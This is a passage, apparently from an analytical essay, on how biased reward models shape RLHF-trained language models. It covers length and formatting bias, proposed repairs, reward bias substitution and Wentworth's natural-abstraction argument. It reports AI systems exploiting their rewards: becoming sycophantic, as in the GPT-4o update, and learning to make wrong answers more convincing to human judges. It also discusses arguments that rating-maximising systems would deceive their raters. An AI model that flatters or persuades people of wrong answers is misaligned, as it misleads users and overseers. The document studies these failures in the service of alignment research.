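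The covariance also explains why surface features can change faster than content. In an example from the previous section, the reward model gave accuracy a weight of 0.041 and length a weight of 0.016. If the policy's answers to a question vary more in length (a variance of 1) than in accuracy (0.1), and the two are uncorrelated, the rates of change are 0.016 for length and 0.0041 for accuracy. Length then increases about four times as fast, although its weight is less than half as large. Zhang and colleagues similarly observe, though informally, that a model can usually change its formatting more easily than it can improve its answers.

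Average scores determine only the early effects of optimisation. Suppose endorsing responses score 0.1 points lower than the others on average, but their scores vary more, with a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.1. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, mild optimisation makes endorsement rarer. Stronger optimisation favours the few highest-scoring responses, and more of these are endorsing ones. Once β falls below 0.4, endorsement is more common than at the start, and at 0.1 its odds are about 20 times the starting odds. A reward model can therefore give sycophantic responses lower scores on average and still produce a sycophantic policy.

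Zhang and colleagues trained small language models using a reward model deliberately biased toward lists and bold text. In *offline* training, the language model writes all its answers at the start, and the reward model ranks them once. In *online* training, the language model keeps writing new answers and the reward model keeps scoring them. Both methods increased the use of lists and bold text, but online training increased it more. After one round with 20,000 prompts, the online version was about as biased as the offline version after 60,000, and later rounds increased its bias further.

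In a separate offline experiment, even the reward model trained on data without lists or bold text made a policy use more of both. That policy started from a model that already used them heavily. The models had only eight billion parameters, but the arithmetic behind the effect does not depend on model size.

### Longer answers

By 2023, researchers had noticed that RLHF made answers longer, but had largely dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. Singhal and colleagues asked how much of the apparent improvement was due to length. They trained seven-billion-parameter models on WebGPT and the two other datasets using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments).

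They then compared rewards before and after training for answers of similar length. If the policy had learned to write better answers, its reward should have risen at every length. After this adjustment for length, only 2% of the increase in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% and 53% on the other two datasets.

A second experiment replaced the reward model with a formula that rewards answers only for being close to a target length. The table shows how often AI judges, simulating human raters, preferred each method's answers to the starting model's.

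| Dataset | Learned reward model | Length-only reward | Longest of eight answers from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human choices) | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack (upvotes) | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD (machine-made preferences) | 63% | 64% | 52% |

Rewarding length alone thus reproduced nearly all of the measured gains. The last column is evidence that the judges did not simply like long answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer on average than the answers from length-only training, yet the judges liked it less. The length-only policy also did worse on these datasets when trained without the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition, so the policy has to reach the target length by being more descriptive.

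These percentages are weak evidence about current systems, because the models were small, the judges were simulated, and several newer reward models penalise length. The experiment still matters as a warning about evaluation, because evaluators cannot tell from a 58% win rate alone whether a policy has learned what raters wanted or only how much to write.

### More convincing but no more correct

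When people can't easily tell whether an answer is right, a policy can gain their approval either by answering correctly more often or by making its wrong answers more persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared people's verdicts on a model's answers with the known correct labels, before and after RLHF. The training did not make the model better at the task, but people approved its incorrect answers more often afterwards and were confident in these mistaken verdicts. Earlier work had produced similar behaviour with rewards designed to be exploited, whereas this study used ordinary training methods.

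Approval can rise even when accuracy does not. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training. People approve 40 of the correct answers each time, but they approve 15 of the wrong answers before training and 25 after. Approval rises from 55% to 65%, so a developer who measured only approval would report that the model had improved.

The covariance formula suggests when to expect this. When a question is too hard for the model, nearly all of its answers are wrong, so correctness hardly varies and the reward can do little to select for it. The answers may still differ a lot in how convincing they are. Today's models can answer many questions that models in 2024 could not, but people also give them harder tasks, whose results are harder to check. The incentive to be convincing also remains. Wang and colleagues found that a leading reward model favours invented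 details, and they speculate that this preference in reward models is one reason language models become more convincing during RLHF.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

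OpenAI traced the sycophancy partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company says the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small change in the weights of the reward signals can be enough to make sycophantic answers more common. Suppose the primary signal scores these answers 0.1 points lower on average, and the thumbs signal scores them 0.3 points higher. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total reward, sycophantic answers score 0.02 points lower overall, but at 30% they score 0.02 points higher, and optimisation starts to favour them.

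Thumbs ratings plausibly favour sycophancy. Users rate replies in their own conversations, usually without a second reply for comparison, and Cheng and colleagues found that people in this position rated sycophantic responses higher. But OpenAI made several changes at once, and The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's new memory feature strengthened the sycophancy, so it is impossible to tell from this episode how much the thumbs data contributed on its own.

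The Decoder also reports that neither OpenAI's usual evaluations nor its small-scale user tests had shown a problem. Some expert testers had expressed concern about the model's style, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because the test results were positive. If the user tests measured how much people liked the replies, they had the same bias as the thumbs ratings and were more likely to count sycophancy as an improvement than to detect it.

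## What happens when a known bias is removed

Developers who know that a reward model overrates long answers can change the data it learns from, the scores it gives or the way they train it. Any of these repairs can nearly eliminate the bias as usually measured. The policy may still get worse, because a repair that shortens its answers can also make them more confident or less accurate.

### Changing the data

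One way to repair the data is to add comparisons that separate the suspected feature from content. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, add some pairs with similar content but different lengths, and others with similar lengths but different content. When lengths are similar, length can't help to predict the choice, so the model has to rely on content. Pairs with similar content let developers teach it how little length is worth by itself. Kim and colleagues report less length bias in the reward model and more concise answers from the policy. (Tie training and the repair by Bharadwaj and colleagues, both described earlier, also work by adding pairs.)

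Rebalancing existing comparisons takes less work but is less reliable. Singhal and colleagues balanced their datasets so that, for any given difference in length, the longer response won about as often as the shorter one. The policy trained on the balanced upvote data wrote shorter answers than the starting model. But the length bias remained with the machine-made preferences, so imbalance can't have been its only source.

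### Changing the score

Developers can also leave the reward model as it is and correct its scores afterwards. In the simplest version, they estimate how much the reward rises with each extra word and subtract that amount for every word. But *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that the relation between length and reward is not linear. Suppose reward climbs steeply up to 300 words and then levels off. Subtracting a fixed amount per word would then favor answers of middling length and penalize very short and very long ones.

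A length correction that Huang and colleagues published in 2025 subtracts a smooth curve from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) applied it to five reward models in *Reward Bias Substitution*. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

That correlation pools responses to all prompts, whereas a policy chooses among responses to one prompt. Suppose a reward model gives 0 points each to two answers to an easy question, which are 100 and 200 words long, and 2 points each to two answers to a harder question, which are 300 and 400 words long. Length makes no difference to the reward within either question, but across all four answers, reward rises by 0.8 points per 100 words. If developers subtract this amount, the pooled correlation falls to zero, and the longer answer to each question now scores 0.8 points less than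 the shorter one.

The published correction seems to have had a similar effect. After it was applied, the four strongest reward models tended to score longer answers lower within individual AlpacaEval prompts, and for three of them the correlation between length and score was stronger than before. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all five models tended to score longer answers higher.

Lamparth and colleagues then used the corrected scores to pick the best of several answers to each prompt, a substitute for training a policy that takes less compute. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two others. On the maths problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points for one model.

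### Changing the training

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, keep every comparison but change how much each one counts. They train a reward model as usual, then sample many slightly altered versions of its weights and record each version's loss on every comparison and on parts of a benchmark. If the versions that do better on a comparison also tend to do better on one part of the benchmark, giving that comparison more weight should improve the model on that part. They use these correlations to calculate a weight for every comparison and train a new model on the weighted data.

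Their benchmark, RM-Bench, pairs correct responses with incorrect ones and presents each in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. The researchers chose weights to lower accuracy where the correct response is longer or more formatted and raise it where the incorrect one is. The table shows the results for a nine-billion-parameter model trained on the Skywork collection.

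| Test | Ordinary training | Reweighted training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: the correct response has the richer style | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal: both have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard: the incorrect response has the richer style | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The gap between the easy and hard tests shrank from 45 points to 17, so style affected the new model much less. Some of the accuracy lost on the easy test had come from the old model rewarding style rather than correctness. But the new model was no better at recognising a correct response when the styles matched.

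Reweighting also caused accuracy to collapse on a group of safety prompts that a system should answer rather than refuse. Wang and colleagues traced this largely to a small class of training pairs and confirmed it by experiment. They then set separate targets for each subject area. This version gained 10.2 points on the hard test and lost only 5.6 on the easy one, but it lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2.

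Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, add penalties to the loss. They measure a list of "shortcut" features in every response, for example by counting characters for length and asking GPT-4o to rate sycophancy from 0 to 10. One penalty grows with the correlation between the reward and each feature. They also change the loss on each comparison to

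−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − λK)

K is close to 1 when the two responses have similar shortcut features and close to 0 when those features differ a lot. Pairs with a high K, where shortcuts cannot explain the preference, need a larger score gap to reach the same loss, so they influence training more. The effect is small because λ never exceeds 0.1. When the model scores both responses equally, a K of 1 increases the pair's effect on the weights by about 5%.

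The resulting model scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model built from the same language model. On RM-Bench, its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Yet its accuracy there was 90.6% on the easy test and 46.9% on the hard one, so it still preferred the incorrect response more than half the time when that response had the richer style. Ye and colleagues did not list formatting as a shortcut, and the model may have kept rewarding it. Scores can also depend on length within each prompt even when the overall correlation is near zero, as in the example of the four answers.

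### Reward bias substitution

Lamparth and colleagues use the term *reward bias substitution* for repairs that reduce one bias but make the policy exploit another. They distinguish the *audit distribution*, the prompts and responses on which researchers measure a bias, from the *policy distribution*, the responses the trained policy produces. The reward-model benchmarks they surveyed use only the audit distribution.

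Their analysis centres on a simple repair called a projection. Researchers choose a list of features φ, such as length and confidence, and find the weighted sum of these features that best approximates the reward on the audit distribution. If g_i is the weight on feature i, the repaired reward is

r(x, y) − g_i · φ_i(x, y)

Suppose each feature has an average of zero and the best approximation of the reward is 0.5 × length + 0.3 × confidence + 1 × accuracy. The remainder is then uncorrelated with all three features. Subtracting 0.5 × length from the reward leaves 0.3 × confidence + 1 × accuracy and the same remainder. If researchers repeat the fit on the same data, they will get a weight of zero for length and the same weights as before for confidence and accuracy. The repair therefore always passes this audit, whether or not length was a bias.

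The effect on the policy depends on how features correlate in its own responses. Suppose that in the starting policy's responses, length, confidence and accuracy follow bell curves with a variance of 1. Suppose also that length has a correlation of −0.4 with confidence, perhaps because shorter answers contain fewer hedges, and 0.3 with accuracy. If β is 1, the policy trained on the repaired reward writes answers that are 0.5 units shorter than those of the policy trained on the original reward. They are also 0.2 units more confident (0.5 × 0.4) and 0.15 units less accurate (0.5 × 0.3).

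Lamparth and colleagues describe this as redirected pressure, though in the example the reward for confidence does not change. The reward for length had been lowering confidence as a side effect, and the repair ended that effect.

They classify repairs by whether the true reward rises or falls and whether any other spurious feature changes. The table shows a simplified version of their examples. It applies the same repair to four starting policies, with accuracy as the true reward.

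| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.15 | Success |
| −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.20 | +0.15 | Contaminated success |
| −0.4 | 0.3 | +0.20 | −0.15 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.15 | Overcorrection |

If the true reward stays the same but another spurious feature changes, the result is called neutral substitution. If neither changes, the repair has silently done nothing. The outcome can also depend on the audit data, because a different set of responses may give a different estimate of g_i.

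The reward model, the repair and the audit data can be identical in all four rows, in which case any score computed from them, such as ranking accuracy, is identical too. Lamparth and colleagues use such a construction to prove that no score on the audit distribution can always tell success from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. This holds even if researchers know the true reward of every response in the audit.

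The theorem shows that audits can mislead, but not how often they do. It also requires audit data that differ from the starting policy's own responses, as the data in standard benchmarks do. Researchers could have predicted every row of the table by measuring the correlations in the starting policy's responses. By the covariance formula in the previous section, the same measurement predicts the early effects of optimisation more generally, though not the effects of strong optimisation.

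A second theorem shows that researchers can tell the outcomes apart if they know the true reward, know which features are spurious, and have responses from two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the repaired reward. They can then compare the averages for the two policies. The theorem is nearly true by definition, since those averages define the outcomes, but it does specify what to measure.

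### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To test this, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, with a second-generation Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response, and trained the model four times at each setting. The table compares the policies trained without a penalty with those trained with the 8-point penalty.

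| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The third measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer is stated with more confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 would mean that stated confidence gives no information about whether an answer is correct. On TriviaQA, the policy answers in its own words. MMLU is multiple-choice, and accuracy on it did not change, so a developer who tested only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success.

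Training without the length penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the changes. Whether it did so by removing a bias is less clear. The researchers chose the penalty's size themselves instead of estimating how much the reward model overrated length, and the model's developers had already curated their data against long answers. The penalty may therefore have favoured shorter answers than an unbiased reward would, and a smaller penalty might have done less harm.

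The same length penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy, but it could favour flattery in other settings, because telling people they did nothing wrong takes fewer words than explaining what they did wrong. Lamparth and colleagues also examined 14,375 responses by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt.

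### What a repair study should report

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on repairs, and none reported enough evidence to establish that the repair worked. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the survey's own retests. One of those two is an earlier method by Fein, Lamparth and others, which still improved results for four of five reward models. Another twelve works reported better policies but did not track a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen did not measure whether the policy improved. Many of these repairs may have worked, but their published results do not rule out substitution.

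A convincing study would start two policies from the same model, train one on the original reward and the other on the repaired reward, and compare them on a quality measure that doesn't come from either reward. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Researchers who can't run full training can use each reward to pick the best of several answers. They should repeat the comparison with a starting model from a different family, because the outcome can depend on the starting model.

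Studies of a repair should also report the scale of the scores before and after it. If a repair halves every difference in score, all rankings stay the same, but the policy moves only as far as it would if β were doubled. The policy may then behave better simply because the optimisation was weaker.

When removing a bias lowers quality, removing only part of it helps to find the reason. If subtracting half of the length term improves the policy but subtracting all of it makes the policy worse, the full correction was too strong. If even a small subtraction makes the policy worse, length probably reflected something people value.

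The classification also needs care because it counts any change in another spurious feature as contamination, even a welcome one. For example, a length repair that improved accuracy and also reduced flattery would be a "contaminated success". Even when many features are tracked, a policy can still exploit one that nobody thought to include.

### Where the standard comes from

Lamparth and colleagues point out that anyone who targets a feature for removal has already judged it spurious. That judgment can be questionable. For example, the features that Ye and colleagues extracted as shortcuts included helpfulness and creativity, as rated by GPT-4o. These ratings may partly measure polish, but a reward model whose scores did not correlate with helpfulness would be a poor guide to what people value. Preference comparisons cannot show which features are spurious, so that knowledge has to come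 from other sources.

Fact checks provide the most dependable evidence. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) teaches a model new facts from documents, using a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct, so ordinary training would have pushed the model away from correct answers that were only worded differently from the reference.

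Yamamoto and Kawahara had a language model check the rejected answers against the reference answers or the source documents. They reversed the preference wherever the rejected answer was correct, and weighted the reversed pairs so that differences in style would cancel out. For example, if two pairs in five contain a factual difference, each of the three reversed pairs gets a weight of 2/3, and the net effect of style is 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0. The resulting model reached 98.2% accuracy on AToKE, a test of facts that change over time.

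The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and the method treats everything the fact check doesn't cover as style. If the reference answers were also clearer, the method would cancel the preference for clarity too. Fact checks can justify repairs for confident errors, invented details and agreement with misconceptions, but they can't determine how much detail a correct answer should contain.

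Expert reviewers can catch some problems that fact checks miss. A pharmacist can judge whether an answer about two medicines leaves out an important warning, and a programmer can tell whether jargon is necessary. But experts may disagree about what makes a good answer. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which three psychiatrists rated identical responses using the same rubric. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings was between 0.09 and 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Interviews showed that consistent differences between them came from incompatible clinical frameworks, so averaging their scores would have hidden a real dispute about what patients need.

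For length and formatting, the best authority may be the raters, once they have had time to reconsider. Their second judgments could also show how much of a bias to remove. In the earlier example, raters chose the longer response in 65% of pairs at first, and in 60% after they checked the facts and took more time. If every pair differs in length by one unit, these rates correspond to weights on length of about 0.62 and 0.41. A good repair would then remove about a third of the weight, whereas the projection removes all of it. Developers would need second judgments on only a sample of pairs, but they would have to suspect a feature before they could ask about it. Some raters will also have no settled view to report.

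None of these sources can show how comforting a system should be to someone who has quarrelled with a friend. A developer who penalises comforting answers is therefore deciding how the system should treat people, and can't justify the penalty as correcting a measurement error.

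## The argument that human values are a natural abstraction recoverable from data

The repairs in the previous section all needed a standard from outside the preference comparisons. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth describes how a capable learner might supply that standard. If a system has formed a concept of human values while learning to predict the world, flawed labels would only have to identify that concept, which is easier than defining it. Wentworth puts the chance that this works at about 10%.

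### From prediction to a concept of values

Wentworth starts with a model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they do, so in a sense it contains their values. But nobody could use it to tell an AI system what to aim for, because reading the values off the positions of the molecules would take an enormously complicated rule. He calls the rule that locates a concept inside a model the concept's *embedding*. A model that predicts people well must contain their values somewhere, but the embedding of those values may not be simple.

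Real networks cannot track molecules, so they have to summarise. Their embedding of "tree", Wentworth's earlier example, can be as simple as one neuron or one direction in the activity of a few neurons. He expected something similar for values, though he doesn't think of them as an object like a tree. In his view, "human" is the natural abstraction, and values are part of the information it contains, just as a branching pattern is part of the information in "tree". A simple concept can cover human values even though evolution assembled them from whatever rules of thumb helped people reproduce, since evolution assembled trees just as haphazardly and "tree" is still a simple concept.

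He gave a 70% chance that many kinds of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, end up with a simple embedding of human values. His main doubt was about how to treat properties of natural abstractions, as opposed to the abstractions themselves.

If researchers could find this embedding by inspecting a network, they would hardly need labels. Wentworth considers this plausible but difficult, partly because nobody knows what kind of mathematical object a representation of values would be, so researchers might see it and not recognise it.

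### Pointing at the concept with flawed labels

The next step is to train the predictor on data about what people want. All such data are a proxy for values, and Wentworth assumes they are so noisy that they fit two explanations equally well: the labels reflect what people value, or they reflect the process that produced them, including its errors. Nothing would lead a system that learned from the labels alone to favour the first explanation. Wentworth argues that a system that already has a simple representation of values can score well by using it as a proxy for the labels, and might never learn to model the process, even though doing so would score better.

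This requires labels that are good enough for the system to tell that values explain them, but too noisy for it to learn how they were collected. Wentworth warns that it may be impossible for labels to meet both conditions. He expects most training objectives to fail because they differ so much from human values that even a little data is enough to tell them apart. Developers might still find a workable objective by trying many and keeping the systems that seem to do what people want. However, this favours systems that look good to the developers, so the problem with the labels recurs in the choice of system.

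Wentworth gives this step a 10–20% chance of success if the first step succeeds. Multiplying by the 70% chance of the first step gives 7–14%, which he rounds to about 10%. He roughly halves that for the long term, since the system would also have to help design successors that stay aligned, and nobody could be sure it was aligned itself.

The essay appeared two years before ChatGPT, but developers now follow the order it described, training models on prediction first and preference comparisons second. A later review of the essay explains why the order could matter. A system that starts from nothing needs many labels to learn a complicated rule, but a few labels may be enough if the rule is short when stated in concepts the system already has. Another review compares this to a stranger who shares no language with the people watching and points to two power outlets in turn. They will think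 of outlets, not of places to avoid touching with a screwdriver.

A system with the right concepts needs fewer labels, but having those concepts does not determine which one best fits the labels. For example, the stranger might have been pointing out the electrician's mistakes.

### How quickly the window closes

Invented numbers can illustrate how much data it might take to leave the window. Suppose raters favour both better and longer responses, and choose the better response in 70% of all comparisons. In a fifth of the pairs, the better response is shorter and wins 50% of the time. In the other four fifths, it wins 75% of the time. According to the *value hypothesis*, raters prefer better responses and make random slips, so the better response should win 70% of every kind of pair.

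If an outcome has a true probability *p* and a hypothesis predicts *q*, each observation provides this much evidence against the hypothesis on average:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Evidence is measured here in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. An ordinary pair provides 0.006 nats of evidence against the value hypothesis (*p* = 0.75, *q* = 0.7), and a pair in which length opposes quality provides 0.087 nats (*p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.7). The average over all pairs is about 0.022 nats.

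A *rater hypothesis*, which adds the effect of length, predicts both rates correctly but takes longer to describe. Suppose it takes 100 extra bits, or about 69 nats. A learner that chooses the shortest combined description of hypothesis and data would then switch to the rater hypothesis after about 3,100 comparisons. With the roughly 80,000 comparisons in the Skywork collection, the learner would keep the value hypothesis only if the rater hypothesis took at least about 2,600 extra bits to describe.

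The learner also needs enough labels to single out values from other concepts. If it has about a million concepts to choose from, specifying one takes 20 bits. The value hypothesis predicts these raters' choices better than a coin toss does, by 0.082 nats per comparison, so its advantage adds up to 20 bits after about 170 comparisons. The window therefore runs from about 170 to 3,100 comparisons.

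Wentworth hoped that noise would hide the collection process. The table shows what happens to the window when coin tosses replace half of the raters' choices, and when length and quality favor different responses in only one pair in fifty.

| Labels | Window opens | Window closes |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 170 comparisons | 3,100 comparisons |
| Half replaced by coin tosses | 690 | 13,500 |
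| Length opposes quality in 2% of pairs | 110 | 24,700 |

Noise makes the window close about four times later, but it delays the opening by nearly as much. A developer with noisier labels therefore needs more of them to point at values and gains little room for error. Making the revealing pairs scarcer works much better, but a developer can do this deliberately only after identifying the bias. If the raters made only random slips, the window would never close, because the value hypothesis would be correct.

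A developer could not detect the switch by checking held-out accuracy. A model of value picks the better response every time and agrees with these raters in 70% of pairs. A model of the raters is no more accurate, because no model can predict more than half of the choices in pairs that raters split evenly. The two models differ only in how confident their predictions are.

The illustration's simplifications affect both edges of the window. Networks don't calculate description lengths, and training may settle on whichever rule it reaches first. Networks also don't have to choose a single hypothesis. A reward model could use a concept of value and add a correction for length, and that correction might take far fewer than 100 bits to describe if the network already represents length. If it takes 20 bits, the window closes after about 620 comparisons.

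### Random noise and systematic errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument without the arithmetic. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will be lethal. One is that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best explanation of their ratings will therefore include the errors, and will correctly predict high ratings for responses that fool people. In the illustration, errors with a compact description keep the rater hypothesis simple. Yudkowsky concludes that a system that perfectly learned and maximised human ratings would kill the raters.

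The writer Zack Davis found this hard to reconcile with experiments on label noise. Neural networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits even when every correct label comes with twenty noisy ones, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than the most common wrong one. He asked why biased ratings would cause a catastrophe rather than a similarly small loss of performance.

The condition at the end of Davis's example partly answers his question. If the noisy labels fall evenly across the ten digits, an image's correct digit receives about three of its 21 labels and each wrong digit two, so the most common label is correct, and more data makes this clearer. The equivalent condition for preference comparisons is that raters choose the better response more than half the time in every kind of pair. The raters in the illustration easily meet this condition in ordinary pairs, but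 not in pairs where the longer response is worse. If they chose the better response in only 45% of those pairs, a network that learned the majority verdict would rank the worse response higher, and collecting more labels would make it more certain of that ranking.

Davis's second argument drew on a distinction the AI researcher Paul Christiano had made between two ways to label videos. A system can predict what label a person would give, or it can work out what the video shows, much as the person does. The two methods can give different labels for a video of a written message offering the viewer $100 to classify it as an apple. A system that predicts people's labels might answer "apple" if it expects the bribe to work. Davis thought that which kind of system training produces depends on details such as the starting network and when training stops, so an argument about perfect learning doesn't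 determine which one will result. He also thought that current language models mostly reason as people do, rather than reasoning about how people will respond.

Wentworth, arguing the pessimist's side, replied that people's predictable mistakes are easy to learn, and that training on internet text makes them even easier to learn. Text that teaches a network what people care about also describes how they are fooled. I think this is a serious problem for the window, which depends on values being easy to represent while the raters' errors remain hard to represent. But a model can be biased without having a concept of its raters. The reward models that Fein and colleagues audited scored confident wrong answers above hedged ones, but they could have learned this from the wording alone.

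The researcher Alex Turner disputes a different step in the argument, the claim that training on flawed ratings produces a system that maximises them. He regards a loss function as a source of updates that shape how a system thinks, and the function need not represent what the developers want. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, even though lifted paws are not the goal. By the same reasoning, a system trained on ratings need not end up pursuing high ratings. Yudkowsky agrees that training on a loss function does not reliably produce a system that tries to minimise it, but he expects such a system to pursue something else that people would not want.

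Turner's point weakens the case that flawed ratings lead to a system that seizes control of the rating process. It is less reassuring about ordinary rater artifacts, because if flattering answers score higher, the updates make flattery more common whether or not the system cares about its score. Turner thinks the main difficulty is that training may instil values nobody intended.

### Having a concept and aiming at it

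In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a 2023 dialogue with Eli Tyre, Wentworth expects a system to use a concept such as happiness to understand the world, even without labels. He doesn't expect training on ratings to make the system plan for happiness, because wherever ratings and happiness differ, it earns more reward by aiming at high ratings.

Tyre asked why a reward model that is slightly wrong should be dangerous. Wentworth answered that small errors are harmless if they are small everywhere. The danger comes from scores that are roughly right in familiar cases but far off in others, because a strong optimiser will find the cases where they are far off. People's everyday judgments can also be far off, he argues. For example, someone who spends 95% of a day at a theme park waiting in line may have a memory of the day in which the lines make up only about 30%, and will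 rate the day accordingly.

Tyre also suggested that timing might help. Early in training, a system has no detailed model of the rating process, so it might first learn a simpler aim, such as not hurting people. He noticed that this requires the system to generalise by just the right amount. It must learn a rule against violating people's bodies from examples of stabbing and shooting, or it will treat a slightly different knife as permitted. But it must not generalise further, to a rule of doing whatever earns a good rating. This is much like Wentworth's window, except that its limits depend on how far the system generalises rather than on how noisy the labels are.

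A system that fails to learn values may learn something other than a model of particular raters. A commenter on *Alignment By Default* pointed out that a good predictor of text would also learn what various groups of people *say* about values. Labels based on what people say would match one of these concepts better than they match values themselves, and the more such concepts there are, the more likely one of them is to fit best. Wentworth agreed and said this was exactly why he expected the approach to fail in most cases, even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true.

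### What people value and how they value it

Wentworth later distinguished the *inputs* to human values from the values themselves, and said that nearly everyone he had talked to about the essay had missed this distinction. He is fairly confident that the inputs are natural abstractions, meaning that people care about things like trees, cars and other people, not quantum fields or random collections of atoms. He is agnostic about whether the values are too, because they vary between cultures much more than the concept "tree" does. In another comment, he explained that his 70% had been for the natural abstraction hypothesis together with the claim about inputs, and raised it to at least 85%. He also acknowledged that the essay had communicated the distinction poorly.

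The higher figure doesn't make the whole plan more likely to work. If the things people value are natural abstractions, a system can understand that a choice between two answers involves, for example, a patient, a medicine and the risk of harm. It still has to learn how people weigh these things, and a few labels can only identify this weighting if the system already represents it. The features that raters' errors depend on may be just as natural. Length and a confident tone are easy to represent, since both would help many kinds of learner predict text.

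The claim that Wentworth left open can also be understood in two ways. Human values could be a concept that most minds would form anywhere, like the concept of a sphere. Or they could be like the shape of the human body, which aliens would probably never think of by themselves but would soon learn if they dealt with people. For a system trained on human text, only the second, weaker claim needs to hold. If it does, the system will probably represent human values, but that is no reason to expect it to adopt them.

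In 2025 Wentworth distinguished human values from "goodness", another concept that labels could pick out. *Human Values ≠ Goodness* describes a person's values as, roughly, whatever they feel a yearning for when they imagine it. Goodness consists of the messages people spread about what others should value, such as sharing toys, obeying teachers and not stealing. The two overlap, especially in loving relationships, but Wentworth thinks they differ a good deal. He also says we don't really know what human values are, or even whether they are a single thing.

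If Wentworth is right, Goodness could be easier to recover from data than values are. Books and websites are full of messages about how to behave, and instructions to raters consist almost entirely of them. Anthropic, for example, told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, and a conscientious worker would follow that instruction whatever they felt. A system that explained the resulting choices by Goodness would fit them well. Learning Goodness instead of values might be an advantage in the case of lying, but Wentworth's examples of Goodness also include deferring to authority and disapproving of harmless desires.

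Several commenters rejected the essay's distinction between values and Goodness. One said he values helping sick friends, although shopping for them mostly annoys him. Another described a 12-year-old who loves a style of clothing she picked up from older teenagers, so that a message from others has become something she wants. Wentworth replied that the style is part of her values if it appeals to her directly, but not if she mainly wants to be liked. A third imagined a sadist who had learned that torturing animals is wrong. On Wentworth's account, the torture is part of the sadist's values and the prohibition is only part of Goodness. Wentworth did not dispute this, but he noted that the sadist would have practical reasons to refrain.

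These disagreements affect how to interpret flattery in preference data. Someone who enjoys hearing that they were right in a quarrel feels something close to the yearning that Wentworth describes, so a reward model that favours such responses might be tracking a value. Wentworth also advises readers to consider whether acting on a feeling will satisfy their values in the long run, and losing a friend over the quarrel probably would not. But a rater's choice records only the immediate reaction. Labels can't point a system to "human values" unless the people collecting them have decided which of these things they mean by the term.

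### Too many candidates

Charlie Steiner objected to the whole approach, arguing that there are too many natural abstractions. If many fairly natural concepts resemble human values, a system can't use naturalness to decide which one to use. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some concepts are more natural than others, and that AI systems will tend to use the most natural candidate. On this view, a concept is more natural the more strongly efficient learning algorithms favour it and the simpler its embedding is in efficient models of the world.

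But according to the essay, that candidate probably isn't the set of values we would be happy for a powerful system to pursue. It may instead be a minimal summary of what various models of those values have in common. A commenter objected that this concedes Steiner's point, since the system would learn something other than the intended values. The author replied that pursuing the minimal summary would not endanger humanity, but did not explain why.

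Even if that is true, a minimal summary would help little with rater artifacts. Different accounts of human values probably agree that a chatbot shouldn't invent facts about drug interactions. They are unlikely to agree on how long an answer should be or how much comfort to offer, so the summary wouldn't cover these. A model would still have to learn them from preference data, and it would learn the raters' habits too.

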